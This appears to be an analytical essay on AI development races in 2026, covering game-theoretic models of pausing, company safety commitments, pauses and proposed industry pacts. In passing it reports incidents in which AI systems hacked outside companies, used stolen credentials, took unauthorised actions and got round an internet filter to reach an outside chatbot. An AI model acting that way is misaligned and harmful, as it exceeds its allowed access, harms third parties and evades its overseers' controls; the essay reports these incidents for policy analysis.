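A two-month safety test uses up the whole lead of a company that is two months ahead, but only a sixth of a twelve-month lead. A rival two months behind can catch up by skipping a test of that length. As in the Armstrong model, the leader has the least room for caution when the race is close.

Outsiders cannot easily measure how far one AI company is ahead of another, because they can compare only released models, and each company keeps newer ones for its own use. Two companies may therefore look level in a public ranking when one already has a much stronger unreleased model.

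When AI speeds up research, a company gives up more progress by waiting, even if its lead, measured in months, stays the same. At twice Anthropic's earlier research speed, a three-month pause gives up progress that would have taken six months at the old rate. Across the range of speedups that METR would not find surprising, that figure runs from about four to nine months.

If better models keep speeding up research, a company that stays a fixed time behind its rival falls further behind in capability. Suppose two companies follow the same path, one three months behind the other, and the speed of research doubles every year. The follower stays three months behind because its research speeds up in the same way when its own models improve. But the gap in capability, measured in months of progress at the starting speed, grows from about 2.8 months to 5.5 after one year and 11 after two.

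For the lead to grow when measured in time as well, the leader needs an advantage that the follower will lack at the same point. Being first could provide that advantage by bringing in extra revenue to pay for more computing power. But a follower can catch up by copying methods or studying the leader's products. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said that explaining what drives the speedup would risk giving others a roadmap to go faster. If he is right, the leader's advantage depends partly on secrecy.

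A company that delays a release can still use the model in its own research, so it loses sales but its research doesn't slow down. Stopping training, or making researchers wait for safety tests before they use a new model, also slows the research. Competition for a research lead therefore pushes companies hardest to weaken these internal precautions.

In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, faster development could make restraint harder. In the earlier example with two firms, permanent pacing was impossible if racing carried a yearly hazard of disaster below 5%. If AI doubles the speed of development while safety research continues as before, that cutoff rises to 15%. A second cutoff, above which the leader would slow down even if its rival raced, rises from 15% to 45%. At a hazard of 8%, two firms that could have held each other back would now race.

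If safety research also doubles in speed, the two cutoffs fall only to 10% and 30%, because the firms still have more growth to lose by pacing than they did before. These calculations hold the hazard fixed, but faster development could easily increase it. If the hazard doubled from 8% to 16%, pacing would be possible again.

### Calling for a slowdown while speeding up

On 12 September, a month into METR's work, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. When METR published its findings in November, news outlets reported Anthropic's doubled speed alongside Amodei's appeal.

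METR's study provides almost no evidence about whether Anthropic changed course after Amodei's essay. The study compared the year up to October 2026 with the period before it, and Amodei published the essay near the end of that year, after almost all the progress that METR measured. A company also needs time to change its plans, so a model that finished training in October could reflect decisions from the summer.

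The doubling by itself also does not show that competition was responsible, since a company with no rivals would work faster too if its tools improved. Anthropic could have doubled the speed of its safety research at the same time, but METR did not establish whether it did. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this check midway through the study, before METR reached any conclusion. The result would have been more useful here than another estimate of speed.

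Because Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, Anthropic could continue at full speed without contradicting him. A company in an assurance game, which wants mutual restraint but doubts its rivals, would be expected to act this way. So would a company that wanted credit for calling for a slowdown without slowing down itself. A study of the year after September 2026 could better distinguish these explanations, especially if rivals had visibly slowed down by then.

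The redactions are better evidence of rivalry than the acceleration is. In the post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that the information was commercially sensitive and that helping others go faster would increase the danger. Competition therefore influenced what the public could learn about the risk. But both reasons favoured secrecy, so we cannot infer from the decision which mattered more.

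### Haste without rivals

Companies might hurry even if they had no competitors. Executives may believe that AI will soon cure diseases and that each month of delay means more deaths. They may want the fame of building it first. They may misjudge the danger. How a company reacts to events would depend on which of these reasons is driving it.

| Main cause of haste | If rivals verifiably slowed down | If evidence of danger grew |
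|---|---|---|
| Fear of falling behind | The company slows down too | It slows down if it expects rivals to do the same |
| Belief in the benefits | It carries on | It slows down if the expected harm outweighs the benefits |
| Ambition | It uses the chance to pull ahead | It carries on unless the danger threatens its own success |
| Misjudged risk | It carries on | It slows down once it accepts the evidence |

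The middle column distinguishes competitive pressure from ambition only in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company under competitive pressure would also carry on, so its behaviour would look the same as an ambitious company's.

There is some evidence that developers misjudge risk. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse to reveal much about the risk. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI would substantially speed up research at an earlier stage. Six months later, METR estimated that a substantial acceleration was under way.

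Outside experts made similar mistakes. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. If people who study the danger full time underestimated the speed, an executive could do so even without pressure from rivals. Competition may still contribute to such errors, because a company in a close race has less time to look for evidence that it should stop.

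Internal records could help distinguish these explanations better than public statements can. If a company shortened a test days after a rival announced a model, and its managers gave that announcement as the reason, competition would be the likely cause. If it shortened tests just as often when no rival was close, another motive would be more likely. thezvi repeated the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thought legislators should want to see METR's full report. To learn why a company hurried, legislators would also need its original test plans, every change to them and the names of those who requested the changes.

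## What one company can promise alone

A company that expects to be tempted later can try to bind itself in advance with a unilateral commitment, a promise it keeps regardless of what other developers do. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, such a promise could benefit the company that made it, but only if its rivals believed it. Rivals have good reason to doubt a safety promise because it usually becomes harder to keep over time.

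Suppose a young company promises to stop work for three months if it ever builds a model with a certain dangerous ability. Stopping would cost it $20 million, and it sees a 10% chance of ever building such a model, so the promise has an expected cost of $2 million. The promise attracts goodwill and recruits worth $5 million, so the company makes it. Some years later it builds the model. It already has the goodwill and the recruits, and stopping now would certainly cost $20 million. If breaking the promise would cost only $8 million, the company does better to break it. Economists call this time inconsistency, and it can arise even if the company was sincere when it made the promise.

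A self-interested company will keep its promise only if the penalty for breaking it, multiplied by the chance that someone notices, is larger than what the company would lose by keeping it. If it would lose 20 and the chance that someone notices is 50%, the penalty has to be above 40. If the company grows until it would lose 200 by stopping, the penalty for breaking the same promise has to be above 400. A vague trigger lowers the chance that someone notices, because the company can say that the promise does not apply yet.

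Outsiders can take a long time to notice even dramatic events. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026), Google disclosed in September, only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini AI had hacked into three companies during a test the previous May. A shortened safety test would be much harder to discover than a break-in.

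### OpenAI's offer to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, written when it was a small non-profit, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for adequate precautions. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

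This is close to the promise that helped the runner-up in the Armstrong model. There, a leader who knew that the runner-up would not overtake could choose complete safety, and both were better off. The Charter clause would have the same effect if the leader believed it, and OpenAI would also contribute its own staff and computers.

The Charter's trigger includes a probability and a period of time, but OpenAI would still have to judge whether the other project shared its values, took safety seriously and was really ahead. By July 2026 many employees of frontier companies thought they might be close to automating AI research. Someone could argue that OpenAI should therefore have been helping Anthropic. OpenAI could have answered that Anthropic was not ahead, or not careful enough, and the Charter would not have settled the disagreement.

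*Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause on stepping aside, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as evidence that OpenAI's structure gave it good incentives. In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which does not mention stepping aside. Altman wrote instead that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". He also noted that OpenAI had become a much larger force in the world.

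Desmarais (2026) concluded in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. That may be right in practice, although the Charter, which contains the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June. Leaving an old promise online while publishing new principles that omit it makes a breach even harder to identify. Stepping aside would also have meant giving up far more in 2026, when OpenAI was one of the largest businesses in the industry, than in 2018, when it was a research project.

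### Promises that depend on rivals

In a conditional commitment, a developer promises restraint only while its rivals meet a stated condition. OpenAI added such a condition in April 2025 to its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tests models for dangerous abilities and decides what safeguards they need. OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective, which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

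The clause makes most sense for misuse. If anyone can already use a rival's system to plan an attack, refusing the same help may prevent little harm. The clause makes less sense for systems that could escape human control, because each additional system adds to the risk that one will escape. If two unsafe systems each have an independent 10% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 19%. In such cases, OpenAI's requirement about overall risk should rule out the adjustment, if OpenAI applies it strictly.

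A conditional promise can sometimes support restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm keeps to a safe pace partly because it expects its rival to race if it speeds up. OpenAI's clause might similarly discourage carelessness in a rival that would suffer if OpenAI weakened its safeguards. But the least careful developer may not mind if others weaken theirs. If four developers block 90% of attempts at misuse and a fifth blocks 20%, a clause like this could let the first four drop towards 20%.

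Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the updated framework singled out this clause. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) complained more broadly that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The post's concerns included the thresholds for cyber abilities and OpenAI's failure so far to work out how to respond to a model at Critical, its highest level of danger. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2026, when it found that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity.

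In August, OpenAI then announced that it was rewriting the framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (2026) describes stronger monitoring, earlier safeguards during development and tougher requirements for the later stages of training. These changes would make OpenAI stricter, but the announcement left open whether the framework would keep the clause about rivals, which lets the company become less strict.

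OpenAI itself decides how to apply its *Preparedness Framework*. Under the 2025 version, the company's leadership can approve or reject recommendations about safeguards, and a committee of its board provides oversight. Outsiders can't always tell who is doing the work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed.

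Anthropic had made a stronger promise, to pause training if it lacked adequate protections, but dropped it in February 2026. Under the new policy, if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, it would no longer pause, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Jared Kaplan defended the change by arguing that a promise to stop alone is meaningless if competitors press ahead. His defence depends on the third premise of the argument about race dynamics. If he is right, keeping the old promise would have put the company at a disadvantage and done little good. But a promise can also influence what rivals expect. In the graver version of the earlier two-developer game, being careful was worthwhile only for a developer that thought its rival was at least 57% likely to be careful too. If dropping the promise lowered a rival's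 estimate of that likelihood from 60% to 50%, the rival would start racing. Dropping the promise could have this effect only if rivals had believed it, and nobody outside those companies knows whether they did.

Under the new condition, Anthropic also commits to less than it may appear to. A company with a large lead can pause without losing first place, so it may be willing to pause even without a promise. The old promise would have made a difference mainly in a close race, where the new policy does not apply.

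| Promise or clause | How clear is the trigger? | Could outsiders see a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | It includes a number, but OpenAI must also judge the rival's values and progress | Hardly, since OpenAI need not publish its estimate |
| OpenAI's clause about rivals, 2025 | A rival's release is public, but "comparable" is a matter of judgement | Partly, since OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment |
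| Anthropic's earlier promise to pause | Anthropic judges whether protections are adequate | Only with good information about its models and safeguards |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Companies hide their newest models, so the size of a lead is hard to judge | Only with information about its rivals as well |

The penalty in every case is mostly a loss of trust. Anthropic dropped its promise in February and still completed the largest initial public offering on record in November. We cannot tell how many staff or customers it lost over the change, but any losses were clearly bearable.

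Both companies have since made promises with even vaguer triggers. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that if Anthropic ever came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". OpenAI said that month that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control by building it. Both statements may be sincere, but the trigger in each is the company's own belief. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, noted that Amodei did not explain how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong and then stop.

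### The race to the top

Anthropic's strategy relies on more than promises. Amodei argues that a company can make the whole industry safer by showing that good practices work, which he calls a race to the top. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and they may copy its practices to compete for staff. The public can also supervise AI better when companies publish detailed accounts of the risks.

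Amodei's main evidence comes from hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice made the difference. Once a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen similar effects with customers and the media.

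This is plausible, but Amodei is describing his own company's success, and he does not name the practices or count the companies that adopted them. A company can also become interested in a practice without spending much on it. thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite a practice to seem a good cultural fit for Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what matters to recruits.

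An AI developer has clearly copied a rival's promise at least once. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI followed. thezvi called both commitments excellent but thought that neither company was providing the full access it had promised. Companies may therefore copy a rival's public promise more readily than the demanding measures needed to keep it.

Events earlier in the year support both sides. Desmarais reports that Anthropic refused in February to give the Trump administration unrestricted military use of its AI, and that the government then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War on 28 February. Anthropic's refusal therefore did not stop the government from getting AI from a frontier developer, which fits the argument about competition. But Anthropic also gained customers when some users boycotted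 ChatGPT in favour of Claude. The dispute was about military use, however, and a company that slowed development might not gain customers in the same way.

Safety practices are likely to spread through a race to the top when they are visible and the sacrifice is small compared with the gain in staff or customers. A company might spend 1% of its computing power on a safeguard if that helped it hire better researchers. It would be much less willing to give up three months of a four-month lead. Such a race could therefore improve safety considerably but have little effect on the pace of development.

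A race to the top could even speed up AI development. Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. The main objection from thezvi is that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can lead the race to the top, which induces others to join both races. He also considers Anthropic's current safety standard woefully inadequate, so copying it would achieve little. Amodei concedes that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is behind, and thezvi sees this as a reason not to lead.

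Whether Anthropic's leadership helps depends on how much safety improves and how much time is lost. Suppose the risk of disaster when dangerous AI arrives is 20%, and each additional year of preparation would cut that risk by a quarter. Suppose also that Anthropic's example lowers the risk by a tenth, to 18%, but its presence at the frontier makes the technology arrive sooner. If it arrives three months sooner, the risk rises to 19.3%, still below the original 20%, but if it arrives six months sooner, the risk rises to 20.8%, and Anthropic has made things worse. The two effects cancel at a little over four months.

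Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei says Anthropic's record validates the strategy, and that the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. thezvi replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes does not. Even a perfect record of sacrifices would not show how much Anthropic had sped up its rivals.

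### The pauses after the summer's incidents

In 2026 several companies stopped work, at least for a while. On 21 July OpenAI announced that one of its AI systems had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (2026) reports that the model had been trying to complete a task. Nine days later Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests.

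After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some work by advanced models that could run code or use the internet. On 7 August it also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 18 August it said it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for models it was preparing to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

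Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* (2026) quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, as saying that people could not resume work until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. This is a better safeguard than a pause of a fixed number of days, because the company cannot simply wait for it to end. But OpenAI also wrote the requirements and decided when its projects had met them.

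The new safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the pause. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. If that applied to all of OpenAI's research, ten months of work would take twelve, and the company would lose about two months of progress every year. It probably applies to only part of the research. Even so, a company can slow down considerably without announcing a pause, and a short pause can attract more attention than a permanent slowdown that delays research more.

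Anthropic revealed its own pause on 31 August. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) says the company had stopped some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) adds that the company also halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside partners. The pause in training covered riskier forms of reinforcement learning.

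OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost", according to its statement *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). OpenAI does not say how large that cost was, and it had reason to emphasise the cost because the statement called for shared standards. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an AI agent in a training run got round a filter and contacted an outside chatbot.

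OpenAI also said that companies increasingly have to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. This uncertainty is one of the premises of the argument about competition. OpenAI had just paused despite it, though it may have made the company keener to resume.

KTVU reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September because its researchers had raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. By Thanksgiving, OpenAI had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to thezvi. OpenAI may have fixed the problem by then, so the later release does not prove that it gave in to pressure. But customers waited at most about two months for a newer Astra.

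Competitors did not wait for OpenAI. On 30 September Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, although few customers could use it at first, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). By late November Google had also released Gemini Neon, which some early users thought handled their hardest problems better than any other model. Google had probably been working on these models for a long time, so the releases are not evidence that it sped up to take advantage of OpenAI's pause.

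### Fourteen days and six weeks

Anthropic announced two further measures on 30 November. It had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised that for the first 14 days after training each new model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

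Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one caused the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

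Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If a company's revenue grows tenfold a year, as in the earlier calculation, delaying all later growth by six weeks would lower its revenue at any later date by about 23%.

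Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after the company went public. The price had been unsteady since the listing and could have risen for other reasons, so one day's trading is weak evidence that shareholders welcome caution. But it counts against the idea that any delay will immediately make them sell.

The waiting period is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends requiring by law. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) interpreted the gap as a sign of pressure from investors. We would also expect this gap in an assurance game, where a company would accept a longer wait if its rivals had to wait too.

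In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found the promise so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. If Anthropic is six generations of models away from losing control of its AI, he reasons, waiting 14 days at each generation would delay the disaster by 84 days. He compares this to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop.

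The figure of 84 days overstates the delay, as Häggström partly acknowledges, because he assumes no progress during the waits. Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the previous model. If each new model makes research 10% faster, a 14-day wait loses about 1.3 days of progress, and six waits lose about eight days. If each new model doubles the speed of research, the six waits lose 42 days.

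A two-week wait changes little at present, because Anthropic's recent models were one to two months apart. But it might matter much more if AI systems could build their successors very quickly. If a model could build a better one in a day, a two-week wait would limit Anthropic to about 26 generations a year instead of hundreds. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow only four to six. Amodei says the wait is meant to prevent a new model from immediately starting work on the next one, and even a short wait helps somewhat with that.

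Two weeks is still very little time to find a hidden danger. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, although it examined the company's research as a whole rather than a single model. The rule also doesn't require Anthropic to find anything out before the 14 days end. Its trigger is fairly clear, except for which models count as advancing the frontier. But only someone with access to Anthropic's internal systems could tell whether a researcher had used a new model on the tenth day.

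Häggström's deeper objection is moral. He believes that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay or prevent it, and he rejects Amodei's reluctance to adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. He supports a strategy called Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness (SURA). Scott Alexander argued against it in November, and thezvi and Vitalik Buterin defended it in reply.

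In the earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm cannot reduce the danger by stopping alone if it is level with a rival that will race whatever happens. The second half of SURA is meant to deal with this. A leading company that gave up billions of dollars would give a much more convincing warning than an essay could, and might change what governments and rivals expected. But the warning might not work, and the company would then have little influence left. Under Häggström's moral principle, it should still stop, because a company should not take part in something that could destroy the world, even if others carry on.

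Amodei's reasons for rejecting a stop go beyond his rivals. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes it can be safe. thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he would, Anthropic is kept from stopping by a lack of assurance that others would stop too. If he would not, competition does not explain why Anthropic has not stopped, though it could still explain the company's pace.

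### What the companies gave up

A company can exercise some restraint alone, even under competition. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped valuable work while their rivals carried on, and neither collapsed. But most of these measures were responses to the company's own incidents, and none has yet lasted long.

| Measure | Did it follow an incident or alarming test? | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pauses | Yes | Two weeks for one kind of training; its largest run restarted on 28 August |
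| Anthropic's summer pause | Yes | Several weeks |
| OpenAI's September pause | Yes | No fixed period |
| Halted rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | OpenAI released Astra 6.2 within about two months |
| Anthropic's delay to pre-training | No | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic's waiting period | No | 14 days for each new frontier model |

A company whose AI has just broken into another business has selfish reasons to pause, because it could face lawsuits, lose customers or see the same thing happen again the next day. Much of the harm would fall on the company, so pausing may be its best choice even if its rivals race. The strong form of the argument concerns the opposite case, where a company bears all the losses from holding back and everyone shares the benefit. The August and September pauses are therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if the danger were serious but had not yet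 caused it public embarrassment.

Anthropic's training delay is better evidence against the strong form, since the company said that no incident prompted it. The delay may still have benefited Anthropic. Fixing 18,000 security issues makes its models harder to steal, and a newly listed company has good reason to avoid another scandal. Amodei was also campaigning for legislation, and he presented the measures as showing that Anthropic believed in his proposals. These motives do not make the delay less useful, but they make it harder to know whether Anthropic would accept a longer one without these benefits.

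If Anthropic's safety work is still unfinished in January and the company delays again while OpenAI and Google keep releasing stronger models, the second delay will be a harder test than the first. Anthropic will already have announced its good intentions and fixed the most obvious problems, and each further week will use up more of a lead that Amodei measures in months.

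## Agreements between companies and the limits set by competition law

Anthropic would find a second delay easier if OpenAI and Google had agreed to wait as well. Under a joint agreement, each company waits on condition that the others do, so none has to go first, and a company that has kept its word can stop waiting if the others break theirs. Separate promises don't give companies this protection, even if they all make the same one.

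In the graver version of the earlier two-developer game, the companies race only because each doubts that the other will be careful. An agreement that frees each company to race as soon as the other does removes much of the risk of being careful alone, and neither has a reason to cheat. In the milder version, each company would gain 20.5 by cheating, so the agreement would also need a penalty, which would have to be above 41 if cheating had a 50% chance of going undetected.

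### What a pact has to settle

The companies would have to decide what to limit. A limit on releases is the easiest for outsiders to check, but it does not slow a company's internal research. A limit on training does slow that research, but if it is set as a fixed amount of computing power, it loosens as methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, after two years a company can train a model that would originally have needed nine times the permitted computing power. A limit on using AI to improve AI would address recursive self-improvement most directly, but any breach would happen inside the company, where outsiders are less likely to see it.

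They would also need a trigger. In an example from the law firm Holland & Knight, a company whose model could exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain success rate would have to obtain specified safety certifications before developing or deploying it further. OpenAI made a similar proposal for the whole industry on 30 November 2026, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds, the first of which would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

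OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, which depends on how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that gives the correct next word a geometric average probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI considers perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ.

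A perplexity score is harder to dispute than a phrase like "comparable safeguards", provided every company uses the same test text. But a company can use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at programming or hacking without lowering its perplexity on ordinary text, so a pact that relied on perplexity alone would push companies towards that kind of training. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations, which the companies would also have to agree on.

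The number of companies that must join before the pact binds anyone also matters. Suppose there are five equal developers. Each one that slows down gives up 3 units of value but makes the world safer by an amount worth 1 unit to every developer, including itself.

| Companies that slow down | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each company that races |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
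| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | – |

No company would slow down alone. If the pact takes effect only when all five companies have signed, each has a reason to sign, because refusing leaves it with a payoff of 0 instead of 2. But a single company that thinks the danger is exaggerated can then block the pact. If four signatures are enough, the pact can take effect despite one refusal, but every company would like to be the one that refuses, because staying out is worth 4 and joining is worth only 2.

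Breaches raise a similar problem. The simplest penalty is for everyone to go back to racing, as in the grim trigger of Fudenberg and Koh's model. With two companies, this threat can be credible. In the example with five, if one company cheats and the other four keep to the pact, those four still get 1 each, but they would get nothing if everyone went back to racing. The cheat may therefore guess that they will keep to the pact. To deter cheating, the pact would need a separate penalty that lowers the cheat's payoff by more than 2, such as a fine or the loss of a certificate that customers insist on.

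### Seoul and the Frontier Model Forum

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish, by a further summit in France in February 2025, a framework setting out which risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds.

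As written, this last promise limited training as well as release, which is more than most later texts have done. But each company chose its own thresholds and could revise them, and no company's promise depended on what the others did. The commitments also contained no penalty and named nobody to decide whether a company had broken them.

Compliance has been mixed. Four more companies signed after the summit, and METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025, so about 60% of the signatories had taken the easiest step, publishing a framework. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before it had published details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the question. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause is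 also hard to reconcile with what the signatories promised about extreme cases, but it had no formal consequences under the commitments either.

The Frontier Model Forum is an older and more modest arrangement. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it in 2023 to work on safety and common standards, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This can help a company fix a flaw that a competitor has already found. But the Forum does not limit its members' training, releases or research, so its survival is weak evidence about whether a pact to slow down would last.

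### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a more ambitious plan on 12 September. It has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
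3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. The second step is the joint agreement. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested it could limit the computing power used for training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. He did not specify what the limits should be.

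Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make models safer. A pact among democratic countries might not provide that much time. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) quotes him as saying that such pacing "will be limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian states, chiefly China. Amodei has since said that this lead seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Even if the companies used all of it, they would gain only the lower end of the delay he hopes for, and a longer delay would depend on the third step.

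Within nine hours, the leaders of three rival companies had responded. Musk wrote "Dario is right", although he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and according to Business Today he said OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators. Hassabis wrote that the essay pointed in the right direction but that the details needed working through. Only Altman clearly matched a specific commitment, and none of the three accepted a particular limit on progress. Musk soon proposed that companies test each other's models before release and include three or four of the leading Chinese developers, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*.

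Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join them. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the White House had considered a joint public and private regulator for AI and had drafted an executive order. The effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Meta could be the fifth company in the example above, either because it hopes to benefit from its rivals' restraint or because it sincerely thinks the danger is smaller. A pact that required every frontier developer to join would fail in both cases. Penalties or rewards might persuade either kind of company to join, and evidence might also persuade a sceptical one.

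### A standards body without a regulator

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already begun to discuss a joint standards body. Rubio-Licht reports that the talks grew out of a July essay in which Hassabis proposed an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the talks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

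Nine days later The Information reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). They had first wanted federal oversight but now planned to go ahead without it. According to 李, the White House had told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

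The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting accidents, specify how companies should carry out their existing promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself or who its members would be, though 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open-source models would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations.

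None of these tasks involves limiting how fast companies develop AI. Tests before release could delay a product, but the developer could train the next model in the meantime. Stan notes that the companies had not set out any enforcement powers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. Among other things, she wants companies to be required to fix the faults testers find.

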